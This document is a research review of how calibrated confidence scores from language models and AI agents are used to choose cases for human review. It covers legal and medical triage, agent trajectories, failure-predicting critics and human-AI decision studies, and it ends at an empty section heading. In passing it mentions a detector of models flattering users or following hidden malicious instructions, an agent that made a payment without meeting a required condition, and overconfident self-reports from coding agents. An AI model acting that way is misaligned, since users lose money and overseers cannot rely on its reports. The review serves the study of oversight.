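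On 201 questions about local news in Marathi, a language of western India, the models' confidence before answering barely predicted which ones they would get right. The AUROC was 0.521 for GPT-5.4 and 0.558 for Sonnet 4.6, and both models were much more overconfident than on ordinary trivia. Translating the ordinary trivia into Marathi had little effect on calibration, so the language alone doesn't explain the worse results. As Kale acknowledges, the local questions also differed from the translated ones in ways other than being local.

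### Whether calibration and ranking compete

Results like these could suggest that a better-calibrated method must rank answers less well. Khanmohammadi and colleagues drew that conclusion in January 2026. They used 347,496 answers by six open reasoning models, including Qwen3 14B, Magistral Small and QwQ 32B, and trained many kinds of predictor to judge whether each answer was correct. No method had both the best AUROC and the best ECE.

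A predictor that uses the text of the model's reasoning had the highest AUROC, 0.672, and an ECE of 0.160. A version that also uses the way the reasoning divides into steps had the lowest ECE, 0.148, and an AUROC of 0.670. The AUROCs differ by only 0.002, while each varied by 0.03 to 0.04 from one reasoning model to another, so for practical purposes the second predictor was the best on both measures.

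The other methods don't show a trade-off either. Across the ten methods in the main comparison, those with lower ECE tended to have higher AUROC, with a correlation of about −0.8. Much of this correlation comes from the models' own stated confidence, which had the worst ECE (0.279) and nearly the worst AUROC (0.603). The researchers also chose each trained predictor's settings using a mixture of the two measures, which would favor methods that are good at both. In preliminary tests, choosing settings for AUROC alone often led to poor calibration, but this benchmark gives little reason to think that improving calibration harms the ranking.

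The low AUROCs matter more for triage. Even the best predictor ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only about two times in three, and more elaborate designs didn't reliably help. The predictors were trained on one group of question collections and tested on another, which is closer to real use than Xie and colleagues' test of retraining.

### Calibrated overall but not on each task

A model can be well calibrated over a mixture of tasks and badly calibrated on each one, because overconfidence on some tasks cancels out underconfidence on others. The insurance system that gave every claim a confidence of 0.97 had the same problem with large and small claims.

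In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Jev 1.13.0, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They used Jev to detect ten kinds of failure in other models' behavior, such as flattering a user or following a hidden malicious instruction. Most of the test sets came from existing benchmarks, and the behavior Jev judged came from five open models.

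Jev's ECE was 0.047 with all the benchmarks pooled, but the median ECE within a benchmark was 0.168. Part of the error within benchmarks comes from small samples, because a bin with only a few decisions rarely has exactly the right share of correct ones. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have had a median ECE of 0.074 on benchmarks this size. Chance doesn't explain the rest, since Jev's ECE was above the 95th percentile for a perfectly calibrated model on 24 of the 31 benchmarks in this analysis.

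Jev's average probability of failure missed the true failure rate by a median of 12.5 percentage points. It was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, and pooling canceled much of the difference. The median AUROC within a benchmark was 0.905. (This AUROC measures whether Jev gives real failures a higher probability than harmless behavior, rather than whether its correct decisions have higher confidence.)

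Confidence was still useful for choosing what to check. When Guo, Deng and colleagues kept only the half of Jev's decisions with probabilities furthest from 0.5, median accuracy rose from 79.3% to 93.3%. On a benchmark with those figures, the other half would be right only 65% of the time and would contain about 84% of the errors. That is a good result for poorly calibrated probabilities, but finding those errors would require reviewing half of all decisions.

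The test ranked decisions within each benchmark, where a shift in all the probabilities does less damage to the ranking. If an operator puts several tasks in one queue, the shifts can move all of a task's decisions up or down the list. Recalibrating each task separately would then improve the choice of cases, but this requires someone to check enough decisions on each task.

### Where recalibration changes the review queue

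Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026) make a theoretical case for calibration in *ConfTriage*. In their system, a language model reads a written description of a lung nodule and states a confidence, which they recalibrate into a probability of cancer. If that probability is close to 0.5, the case goes to a specialized image model instead of a person. They report that the language model settled 76.5% of the cases and the combined system had an F1 of 88.2%. They also present a theorem with a bound, which depends on the calibration error, on how far the system can fall short of the best possible rule for handing over cases.

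The theorem can't hold for ordinary calibration error if the best possible rule may use everything known about the nodule. A model that gives every nodule the overall cancer rate has a calibration error of 0 but, like Scorer A, doesn't help choose cases. Such a limit does hold if the error means the average distance between p and each nodule's true probability, but good calibration doesn't guarantee that this distance is small.

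Recalibrating p, the probability of "yes", can still improve the choice of decisions for review in this design. Confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so a recalibration that keeps the nodules in order of p can change their order of confidence. A strictly increasing recalibration of the confidence scores themselves would leave the review list unchanged.

Suppose a model understates the risk of cancer. It gives one nodule a cancer probability of 0.20 and another 0.45, when the true rates for nodules with those scores are 0.50 and 0.80. Before recalibration, it classifies both nodules as harmless, with confidences of 0.80 and 0.55, so the second goes to review first because its confidence is lower. After recalibration, the first nodule has a confidence of 0.50 and goes to review first, while the second is classified as probable cancer with a confidence of 0.80. The review order has reversed,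 even though the second nodule still has the higher estimated risk.

For yes-or-no questions, calibration can affect which cases a reviewer opens even when the number of cases is fixed. The effect is probably largest when a model's probabilities lean toward one answer, as Jev's did on many benchmarks.

### A test on human rights cases

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) tested whether combining several methods for handling uncertainty improves predictions about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the newest general-purpose models in the experiments covered here, each read the facts of 200 cases and predicted whether the Court had found a violation, as it had in half of them. The models gave a probability for each whole case and a score for each paragraph of facts. A pipeline then combined the paragraph scores.

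GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.851 for separating violations from other cases when used directly, and 0.783 with the pipeline. A simple control that scored paragraphs by their word frequencies reached 0.831 with the same pipeline. The 95% intervals overlap, so the ranking of the three is uncertain, but all three were tested on the same cases, so a case-by-case comparison would be more sensitive. Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.830 without the pipeline and 0.816 with it.

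The effect on calibration was much clearer. The ECE rose from 0.205 to 0.463 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.158 to 0.457 for Opus 4.8. One of the methods starts from the share of violations in the training data, 89.8%, and counts a paragraph as evidence against a violation if it scores lower. In one case where the Court did find a violation, Opus 4.8 gave the nine paragraphs scores between 0.56 and 0.97, with an average of 0.79. All nine scores were above 0.5, but five were far enough below 0.898 to outweigh the other four, and the method put the chance of a violation at 0.121.

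Saka argues that such a pipeline is valuable for choosing which cases to settle automatically and which to send to a lawyer. He removed the worst component and added a step that settles a case automatically only when a single answer remains plausible.

| System | Cases cleared automatically | Share of its errors sent to review | Error rate among cleared cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 51% | 69% | 14% |
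| Opus 4.8 with pipeline | 22% | 87% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 59% | 68% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 with pipeline | 22% | 87% | 20% |

The last column gives the share of cleared cases that were wrong. The pipeline sent more of its errors to review, but it also sent about 78% of all cases there, compared with 41% to 49% for the models alone. The cases it cleared were wrong more often. On these figures, the improvement came from reviewing more cases rather than from choosing them better.

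In a later version, Saka recalibrated the combined scores and set a separate threshold for each answer, aiming to keep the error rate among cleared cases below 5%. On the full set of 1,000 test cases, that error rate fell from 14.1% with the untuned thresholds to 3.2%. The share of cases cleared also fell, from 29% to 14%, so the later version needs more of a lawyer's time. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had scored only 200 cases, so this result must come from the word-frequency scores.

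About 90% of the cases in the full set were violations, so answering "violation" every time would be wrong only 10.2% of the time. The untuned thresholds had a higher error rate than that on the cases they cleared. The tuned thresholds did much better, and probably not just because they cleared fewer cases. With a looser error limit of 10%, they cleared 196 cases in 1,000 and got about 7 wrong, while the untuned version cleared 291 and got about 41 wrong. The untuned version could match this by clearing 95 fewer cases only if those 95 included about 34 of its errors.

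This is good evidence that carefully set thresholds can help, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from recalibration and how much from treating the two answers separately. The error limit was also unreliable for the rarer answer. Among cases without a violation, errors exceeded the limit in 46% of random divisions of the data, because each division had too few such cases to set the threshold accurately.

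### Why a threshold may not suit another model

Keeping the same review rule, such as reviewing every answer with confidence below 0.90, is risky when an operator replaces one language model with another, because models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. In measurements by Xie and colleagues, GLM-4 9B chose the most sensible continuation of a text 83.3% of the time and Qwen3 4B did so 79.6% of the time. Their AUROCs were also similar, at 0.827 and 0.809, but GLM-4 had an ECE of 0.016 and Qwen3 had one of 0.182.

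Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so GLM-4's average confidence was between 0.82 and 0.85. If Qwen3's calibration error came entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.98. A threshold of 0.90 would then send at most 22% of Qwen3's answers to review, and probably a much larger share of GLM-4's. Reviewing the least confident 10% of each model's answers would keep the share equal, because that rule doesn't depend on the size of the scores. An operator who needs a fixed threshold should set it separately for each model, using answers whose correctness is known.

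A few labeled cases may not be enough to choose a good threshold. Guo, Deng and colleagues used ten labeled cases from each benchmark to choose a new threshold for Jev, which raised its median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793. But on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, the same procedure lowered F1 by 0.025.

Models given the same written instructions can also differ in how readily they assign a label. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, asked five models to label teachers' messages to an AI system with any of 72 codes for their subject and purpose. GPT-4o assigned 27% of the codes that human coders had assigned, and about 50% of its own codes matched theirs. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 50% and 42%. These rates imply that GPT-4o assigned roughly half as many codes as the human coders, while Opus 4.8 assigned somewhat more than they did. The comparison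 doesn't directly test a threshold, because it uses codes rather than confidence scores, but it suggests that some models need more evidence than others to assign a code under the same instructions.

The same experiment also casts doubt on counting every disagreement with a human coder as an error. An education researcher compared pairs of human and model codings without knowing which was which, and preferred the human version 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet the models agreed with the human coders much less than the human coders agreed with each other, which would normally suggest that the models did worse. There was only one such judge, and the coding task leaves unusual room for interpretation. Still, if researchers had used the human codes as the correct answers, they would have counted some sound model decisions as errors, and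 a confidence score that ranked those decisions highly would have looked worse than it was.

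## Experiments with agents that take many steps

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. It might search a travel site, read the results, fill in a form and pay. The sequence of actions and observations in one attempt is called a trajectory. A person overseeing agents has to choose which trajectories to check and when.

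Suppose an agent booking a flight misreads the date at step 3. It then finds the cheapest flight on the wrong day, enters the passenger's details correctly and pays at step 12. The error carries forward because every later step relies on the wrong date. It is also unclear whether a later step, such as step 7, counts as correct when the agent carried it out properly but for the wrong day. If the agent's confidence drops only at step 13, when the confirmation arrives, the warning comes too late to prevent the payment.

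The value of a review depends on its timing as well as on the risk of failure. Lin and colleagues define the advantage of intervening as the expected outcome if someone steps in now, minus the expected outcome if the agent continues. Suppose two agents each have a 40% chance of failing. If one is about to open the wrong file and the other is about to email the wrong person, the second needs attention first, because nobody can take back the email.

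### Confidence in each step and in the whole task

Lin and colleagues use the example of a coin to show why multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong chance that a task succeeds, even when the confidence in every step is calibrated.

Multiplying calibrated confidences for each step can give the wrong probability that the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task has two steps, both of which must succeed, and one coin toss decides both. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, the task succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the task never succeeds. In both cases, each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each step and the product is 0.25.

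The difference comes from the correlation ρ between the two steps. If they succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both probabilities at 0.5, the chance that both steps succeed is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which is 0.5 for ρ = 1 and 0 for ρ = −1. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same results if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. The product is then 0.5 × 1 for ρ = 1 and 0.5 × 0 for ρ = −1. But an agent that has misread a date usually doesn't know that an earlier step failed.

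The example also depends on what counts as a correct step. We could call a step correct only if the task can still succeed after it. In the second version, the first step would then never be correct, because the task is lost whichever way the coin lands. A confidence of 0.5 would no longer be calibrated, and the puzzle would disappear. But nobody can observe this label while the agent is working, because that would require knowing whether the task can still succeed, which is the original problem.

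Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it in the right place. ALFWorld includes a planner that works out the remaining steps to the goal, so they could label a step wrong if it made the remaining plan longer. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.49, but the measured chance of getting through them without a wrong step was 0.62. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.14 and 0.27. Wrong steps tended to occur in the same trajectories, so more trajectories had no wrong steps than multiplication predicts.

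Overconfidence at individual steps can cause more miscalibration than correlation between the steps. If an agent reports 0.95 confidence at each of four independent steps but is right 85% of the time, the product of its reported confidences is 0.81, while the true chance that all four steps are right is 0.52. Lin and colleagues saw this effect in chains of four unrelated questions, where ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers to 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the correlation.

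### Stated confidence compared with a count of steps

An agent can also state the chance that the whole task will succeed and update it at every step. Lin and colleagues tested these forecasts with four models and compared them with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. AUROC here is the chance that a step from a successful trajectory has a higher forecast than a step from a failed one.

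| Agent | Task | Success rate | ECE of stated forecast | AUROC of stated forecast | AUROC of step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 65.7% | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 51.4% | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 31.7% | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from several articles. Agents could take up to six steps per question, compared with 50 per task in ALFWorld. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts ranked steps slightly better than the step count did, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the four models, ranked steps clearly better than the step count did on the same questions, but its ECE was 0.248. On ALFWorld, both agents' forecasts ranked steps much worse than the step count did.

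Calibration also changed greatly during the trajectories, which the overall ECE did not show. Qwen2.5-32B understated its chance of success by 17 percentage points at the first step and overstated it by 32 points at the sixth. Recalibrating all the forecasts with one curve reduced the overall ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Few trajectories lasted that long, so the late steps had little weight in the average.

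All four models were overconfident late in their trajectories. In the last ten steps on ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B overstated its chances of success by 42 percentage points and Llama by 83. Part of the reason is that easy tasks finish early, so the trajectories still running are mostly ones that are going badly. An agent that kept repeating its initial forecast would therefore become overconfident.

The same drift may explain why Llama's AUROC fell below chance. Its errors imply that its average forecast rose from at most about 0.62 in the first ten steps to at least 0.83 in the last ten. Since long trajectories mostly failed, any forecast that rises with the step number tends to rank failures above successes. Using the step number as the forecast would give an AUROC of about 0.23, close to Llama's 0.29.

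Recalibration then turned Llama's forecasts into an extreme case of Scorer A. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of forecasts, so it set nearly all of them to 0.11, the success rate over all steps. That rate is lower than the 31.7% of trajectories that succeeded, because failed trajectories have more steps. The ECE fell below 0.001 and the AUROC was 0.498.

The step count can rank an agent at step 45 below one at step 3, but it can't distinguish between 20 agents that are all at step 3. Its high AUROC on ALFWorld therefore doesn't mean that it would help a reviewer choose among those 20.

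On ALFWorld, the first wrong step came early, about a third of the way through the trajectory for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama. Average confidence in that action was 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.84 for Llama, so a reviewer looking for low-confidence actions would probably have missed many of these errors. In about 60% of the affected trajectories, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of these trajectories succeeded for Qwen3.5-9B and 8% for Llama, because the agents had used up too many of their 50 steps.

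Avoiding wrong steps did not guarantee success either. On the same figures, among trajectories without a wrong step, about 22% of Qwen3.5-9B's and 29% of Llama's failed. A step that made no progress still counted as correct if it didn't lengthen the plan.

The long trajectories all came from small open models in a simulation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted only the short task. The results show that agents can be well calibrated on average but overconfident late in a trajectory. They don't measure how large this late overconfidence is in current agents on long tasks.

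### Training an agent to predict its own failure

An agent's forecasts can rank steps correctly because the agent recognizes a hard task, because the forecasts reflect how long it has been working, or because it detects that this attempt is going badly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates these explanations. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at each step the chance that its current attempt would succeed. The main reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is 1 minus the Brier score, so the agent earns the highest average reward by reporting its true chance of success.

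In the offline tests, Hathidara trained and tested the model on recorded trajectories. Training improved the ranking in all three environments: ALFWorld, the text games of TextWorld and the simulated online shop WebShop. The table compares the trained confidence with a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | AUROC of step number and output length | AUROC after training, with those two factors removed |
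|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The simple predictor ranked steps better than the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld, and worse in WebShop. Much of the apparent foresight could therefore have come from the step number and output length. But the last column shows that training also added information beyond these two factors. Before training, the corresponding values were close to chance (0.479 to 0.534).

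The choice of reward made little difference in WebShop, where six kinds of reward gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882. One of the six was based only on the order of the confidence scores. Training for accurate scores improved their order about as much as training for the order itself, which was not the case for the image classifiers that Zhu and colleagues tested.

Hathidara also trained agents online, while they were acting in ALFWorld. Each agent made six attempts at a task, which made it possible to compare good and bad attempts. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The AUROC for the first three steps rose by only between 0.048 and 0.101, depending on the version of the reward. For a control agent that received no reward for accurate confidence, it rose by 0.019, with an interval that included zero.

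Most of the improvement came from recognizing, from the first step, which tasks the agent would fail. Telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task remained hard, although there was some early signal in TextWorld. An operator could use this kind of confidence to give hard tasks to a person at the outset, but it would help much less in finding the one attempt in six that had just made a mistake.

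The evidence on that last point is limited. It comes only from tasks with both successful and failed attempts, and there were few of these. Hathidara also trained each online version only once. A larger model might detect more of its own mistakes than this 7-billion-parameter one.

### Tools, software tasks and past runs

An agent's calibration also depends on its tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026) found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, made agents severely overconfident. They attribute this to noise in the retrieved information. Tools for checking work, such as code interpreters, reduced miscalibration because they return definite feedback, such as whether a program runs or fails.

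An operator who puts both kinds of task in one review queue would therefore need to calibrate separately for each, as with Jev's tasks. Xuan and colleagues also trained agents for both accuracy and calibration, and report that the improvement carried over from local training environments to noisier web searches and to mathematics.

*Does Confidence-Gating Work?* tested whether low confidence identifies the decisions that need human review. It covered 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four benchmarks. Confidence was useful on structured question answering but of little use on SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes problems in real software.

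The study is small, and its author trusts the difference between kinds of task more than the exact estimates. Both models are old by late-2026 standards. Software repairs differ from exam questions in length, difficulty and grading, so the comparison can't show which of these made confidence less useful. Another test, of agreement between repeated answers, used only 110 cases, and the author calls it exploratory.

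Newer coding agents are overconfident too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) used the same model to write software changes and to judge them, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. After finishing the work, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the changes succeeded. Anyone who relied on that average would expect 27% of the changes to fail, when 65% did. These averages don't show whether the model was less confident in the changes that failed than in those that succeeded.

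Other signals can rank software tasks fairly well. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates confidence from a bank of past runs instead of asking the agent. On SWE-bench Verified, this gave AUROCs between 0.775 and 0.846 for four models. On AppWorld, where failed attempts often look clean, it averaged 0.86, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence. The poor result in the confidence-gating study may therefore be due more to the signal it used than to software tasks themselves. These estimates are made after the agent finishes, so they could help a reviewer choose which changes to read before accepting them, but not decide when to interrupt the agent.

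### Accurate warnings that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a warning triggers an intervention. They trained a small language model as a critic to predict, from an agent's steps so far, whether its attempt would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.936 on held-out tasks.

The critic then monitored three agents, based on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. When it estimated the chance of failure to be above 0.6, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and sent the agent a message that failure was likely. Each attempt could have up to 15 actions and three interventions.

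The researchers tried both interventions with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities recalibrated by temperature scaling. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. GAIA is a collection of tasks for a general assistant, many of which require web searches and other tools.

| Task and agent | No intervention | Undo, raw | Undo, recalibrated | Message, raw | Message, recalibrated |
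|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| HotpotQA, GLM | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| GAIA, Qwen | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| GAIA, GLM | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
| GAIA, MiniMax | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
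| ALFWorld, MiniMax | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

No intervention improved any agent on HotpotQA or GAIA. Even the least harmful one lowered MiniMax's score by 30 percentage points on GAIA and 25.5 on HotpotQA. The best result was a gain of 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, where the agents failed most tasks even without intervention. According to the paper, no intervention did harm on ALFWorld, but three of the 12 results in its table are slightly below the baseline. The GAIA figures are imprecise because there were only 30 tasks.

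Recalibration raised the success rate in nine of the 18 comparisons and lowered it in the other nine. When there are only two possible outcomes, temperature scaling keeps the critic's warnings in the same order and changes only how many pass the threshold of 0.6. For GLM, the fitted temperature was 8.81, so a raw probability had to exceed 0.97 to trigger an intervention. For MiniMax, the temperature was 1.05, which kept the raw threshold close to 0.6.

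This was also a weak test of calibration. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.245 to 0.136 for Qwen and from 0.355 to 0.150 for GLM, but only from 0.133 to 0.129 for MiniMax. The "calibrated" critic's probabilities were still well short of accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how a critic with accurate probabilities would perform.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the results by counting two kinds of change. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention. Let r be the share of those failures that become successes with intervention, and d the share of would-be successes that become failures. The change in the success rate is then

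p·r − (1 − p)·d,

which is positive when p > d/(r + d). This is the value-of-review formula with equal losses and no cost of review.

In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56 for Qwen. Intervention should therefore help if the agent fails more than 0.56/0.68, or about 82%, of its tasks. It failed about 89%, so the rule predicted a gain of 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or 4.7 percentage points. This matches the pilot's best result because the rates came from the same runs.

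The full test of 202 tasks is a fairer check. Qwen failed 94.2% of them, so the pilot's rates would predict a gain of about 8 points, but the actual gains were between 1.1 and 2.8 points. Intervention did help, but by much less than predicted. The pilot's estimate of d was unreliable because an agent that succeeds 10.7% of the time completes only five or six of 50 tasks on each pass. If the agent's results vary between runs, some of the recoveries and disruptions would have happened without intervention.

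The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, yet on HotpotQA even the least harmful intervention made MiniMax fail at least 40% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. This may be because the critic can raise a false alarm at every step. If it had a 10% chance of doing so at each step, independently of the others, 65% of successful ten-step trajectories would trigger at least one false alarm. The AUROC also comes from 1,372 samples of only 21 test tasks, and may partly reflect an ability to recognize hard tasks.

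Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a critic that predicted failures perfectly would add only 4 to 8 points, because agents often can't use a correction in the middle of a task. They suggest letting several attempts finish and choosing the best.

These experiments give indirect evidence about human review. Unlike either automatic intervention, a person could recognize a false alarm and leave the agent alone, or supply the fact it was missing. People's r and d may be much better, but measuring them requires tests with people or evidence such as approval logs from deployed agents.

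### Which failures an intervention can repair

The rule d/(r + d) helps an operator decide whether to use an intervention at all, because its rates cover every task. To choose individual cases, the operator needs the rates among the cases that a confidence score selects. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) applies the same formula to those cases alone, where p is their error rate, r is the share of their errors that the intervention repairs, and d is the share of their correct decisions that it spoils. A score that perfectly identifies errors has an AUROC of 1, but if every replacement answer is also wrong, r is 0 and the intervention only wastes money.

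Sethi came close to this extreme in tests with Qwen2.5-3B. The system asked the same question in three wordings and measured how often the answer stayed the same. If fewer than half of the answers agreed with the original, the system replaced it. The agreement score had an AUROC of 0.990, but the check did not change the result of any task, and it more than quadrupled the number of calls to the model.

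A larger test with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could not show whether replacing answers improves success rates, because the checks never replaced any of the answers to its 60 mathematics problems. In a separate diagnostic test, the original answers contained only four errors. Even if an intervention had corrected all four without introducing new ones, the result would not have been statistically significant. When all changes go in the same direction, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six, because five would all go in the same direction by chance 6.25% of the time. Researchers testing a review policy should therefore first check that the original system makes enough errors for an improvement to be detectable.

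Even when there are many errors to repair, an intervention's success depends on what kind they are. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, using nearly 900,000 trajectories from four models on nine benchmarks. One intervention returned error messages to the agent and allowed up to three retries. Among the attempts that Qwen3.5-9B had failed without this feedback, they compared those that had produced a visible error signal with those that had not.

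| Benchmark | Failures repaired, with an error signal | Failures repaired, without one |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 76.9% | 1.3% |
| Hotpot, with the evidence supplied | 63.5% | 1.8% |
| Hotpot, with search | 24.2% | 1.5% |
| Spreadsheets | 21.5% | 17.4% |

On SQuAD, a benchmark of short answers from a passage, nearly all of the agent's repairs corrected the format of an answer rather than its content, so the large gap there mostly shows that an agent can fix its formatting when told to. On a programming benchmark, 70% to 76% of attempts exposed an error, but the agent repaired at most 2% of these because the test results didn't indicate what to change. On spreadsheets, it fixed about two-thirds of the errors it responded to, but only about a fifth of those attempts ended with a correct spreadsheet.

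Some serious errors produced no signal. In a test of whether the agent followed procedures, it made a payment without meeting a required condition. The payment went through normally, so there was no error message. Adding an instruction to check the condition helped.

These results suggest that human review might help most with errors that leave no error message, although Jin and colleagues did not test this. Automatic retries already handle many badly formatted answers, while a person who knows the rules could notice the improper payment. If so, reviewers should look first for likely errors of this kind, even when other trajectories are more likely to fail.

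Two systems in the study chose an intervention separately for each task. One assigned tasks to different configurations, and the other escalated them after signs of failure. Neither did better than a simple fixed configuration. Choosing once for each benchmark worked better. The researchers labeled the results of 20 tasks, picked the model that did best on them and used it for the rest of that benchmark. This gave higher performance at lower cost than always using the stronger model.

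## Experiments with people who are shown confidence scores

The experiments below all study systems that give advice, where the person sees every case along with the system's answer and confidence score, and makes the final decision. In a review queue, the score determines which cases the person sees at all. Because the experiments measure whether people accept the system's answers, they provide more evidence about how well people review a case than about which cases they should review.

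### Calibrated scores and the person's own judgment

People tend to trust a system more when its confidence is higher. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that this sensible habit can rule out the best decisions even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. This can happen when the person has information that the model doesn't.

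Suppose a model assigns a 0.80 probability of disease to 100 lung scans and 0.60 to another 100. A doctor who also knows each patient's history forms a first impression before seeing the model's score.

| Model's probability | Doctor's first impression | Scans | Scans with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Suspicious | 80 | 76 (95%) |
| 0.80 | Not suspicious | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| 0.60 | Suspicious | 50 | 30 (60%) |
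| 0.60 | Not suspicious | 50 | 30 (60%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's impressions are informative too. But among the scans that don't worry the doctor, disease is three times as common at 0.60 as at 0.80. This could happen if the model misclassifies old scars as disease and the doctor recognizes them from the patient's history. For these scans, the doctor should accept the model's diagnosis at 0.60 and reject it at 0.80.

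That policy gets 152 of the 200 diagnoses right. A doctor whose trust never decreases as the score rises can get at most 142 right, which is as many as the doctor gets right on first impressions without the model.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human-alignment. Write b for the model's probability of "yes" and h for the person's own probability before seeing b. The model is perfectly aligned with the person if

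P(yes | b, h) ≤ P(yes | b′, h′) whenever b ≤ b′ and h ≤ h′.

Under perfect alignment, the true rate never falls when both probabilities rise or stay the same, and at least one of the best possible policies follows the sensible habit. A weaker version of alignment allows violations of up to α once a small share of the cases is set aside. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, following the habit then lowers accuracy by at most 2.5α.

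One way to achieve alignment is to multicalibrate the scores within each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the 20 scans would then get a score of 0.20 and the 80 suspicious ones would get 0.95, so the doctor could get all 152 right by following the scores.

This remedy requires the doctor to form an impression of the case first. When the system selects cases for a review queue, nobody has looked at them yet, so the remedy can't improve the selection. It could still help the doctor decide what to do with a case after opening it.

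### Evidence from four tasks

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for this effect in existing data. Participants judged the period of a painting, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, which US city a photograph showed and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The analysis used 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the US, who answered each question before and after seeing the AI's probability.

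| Task | ECE | Largest alignment violation | AUC, people alone | AUC, AI alone | AUC, people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.066 | 0.013 | 79.0% | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| Paintings | 0.084 | 0.058 | 72.7% | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Sarcasm | 0.085 | 0.224 | 82.5% | 89.9% | 86.5% |
| Income | 0.109 | 0.298 | 77.3% | 80.0% | 79.9% |

(AUC here measures how well the probabilities separate "yes" cases from "no" cases, not correct decisions from wrong ones.)

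People followed the sensible habit of moving further toward "yes" when the AI's probability was higher, whatever they had thought at first. The advice improved their answers on every task, but they did better than the AI alone only on the cities task, which was the best aligned. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez consider this support for their theory.

The support is weak, however. People were only 0.1 points behind the AI on income, where the gap should have been largest if misalignment were the main obstacle. They were 4.7 points behind on paintings, the second-best-aligned task. Each task also had only about 32 questions, or about four for each of the eight levels of AI confidence in the analysis. The paper cautions that it compares different tasks and doesn't vary alignment within one.

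### A card game with a calibrated AI

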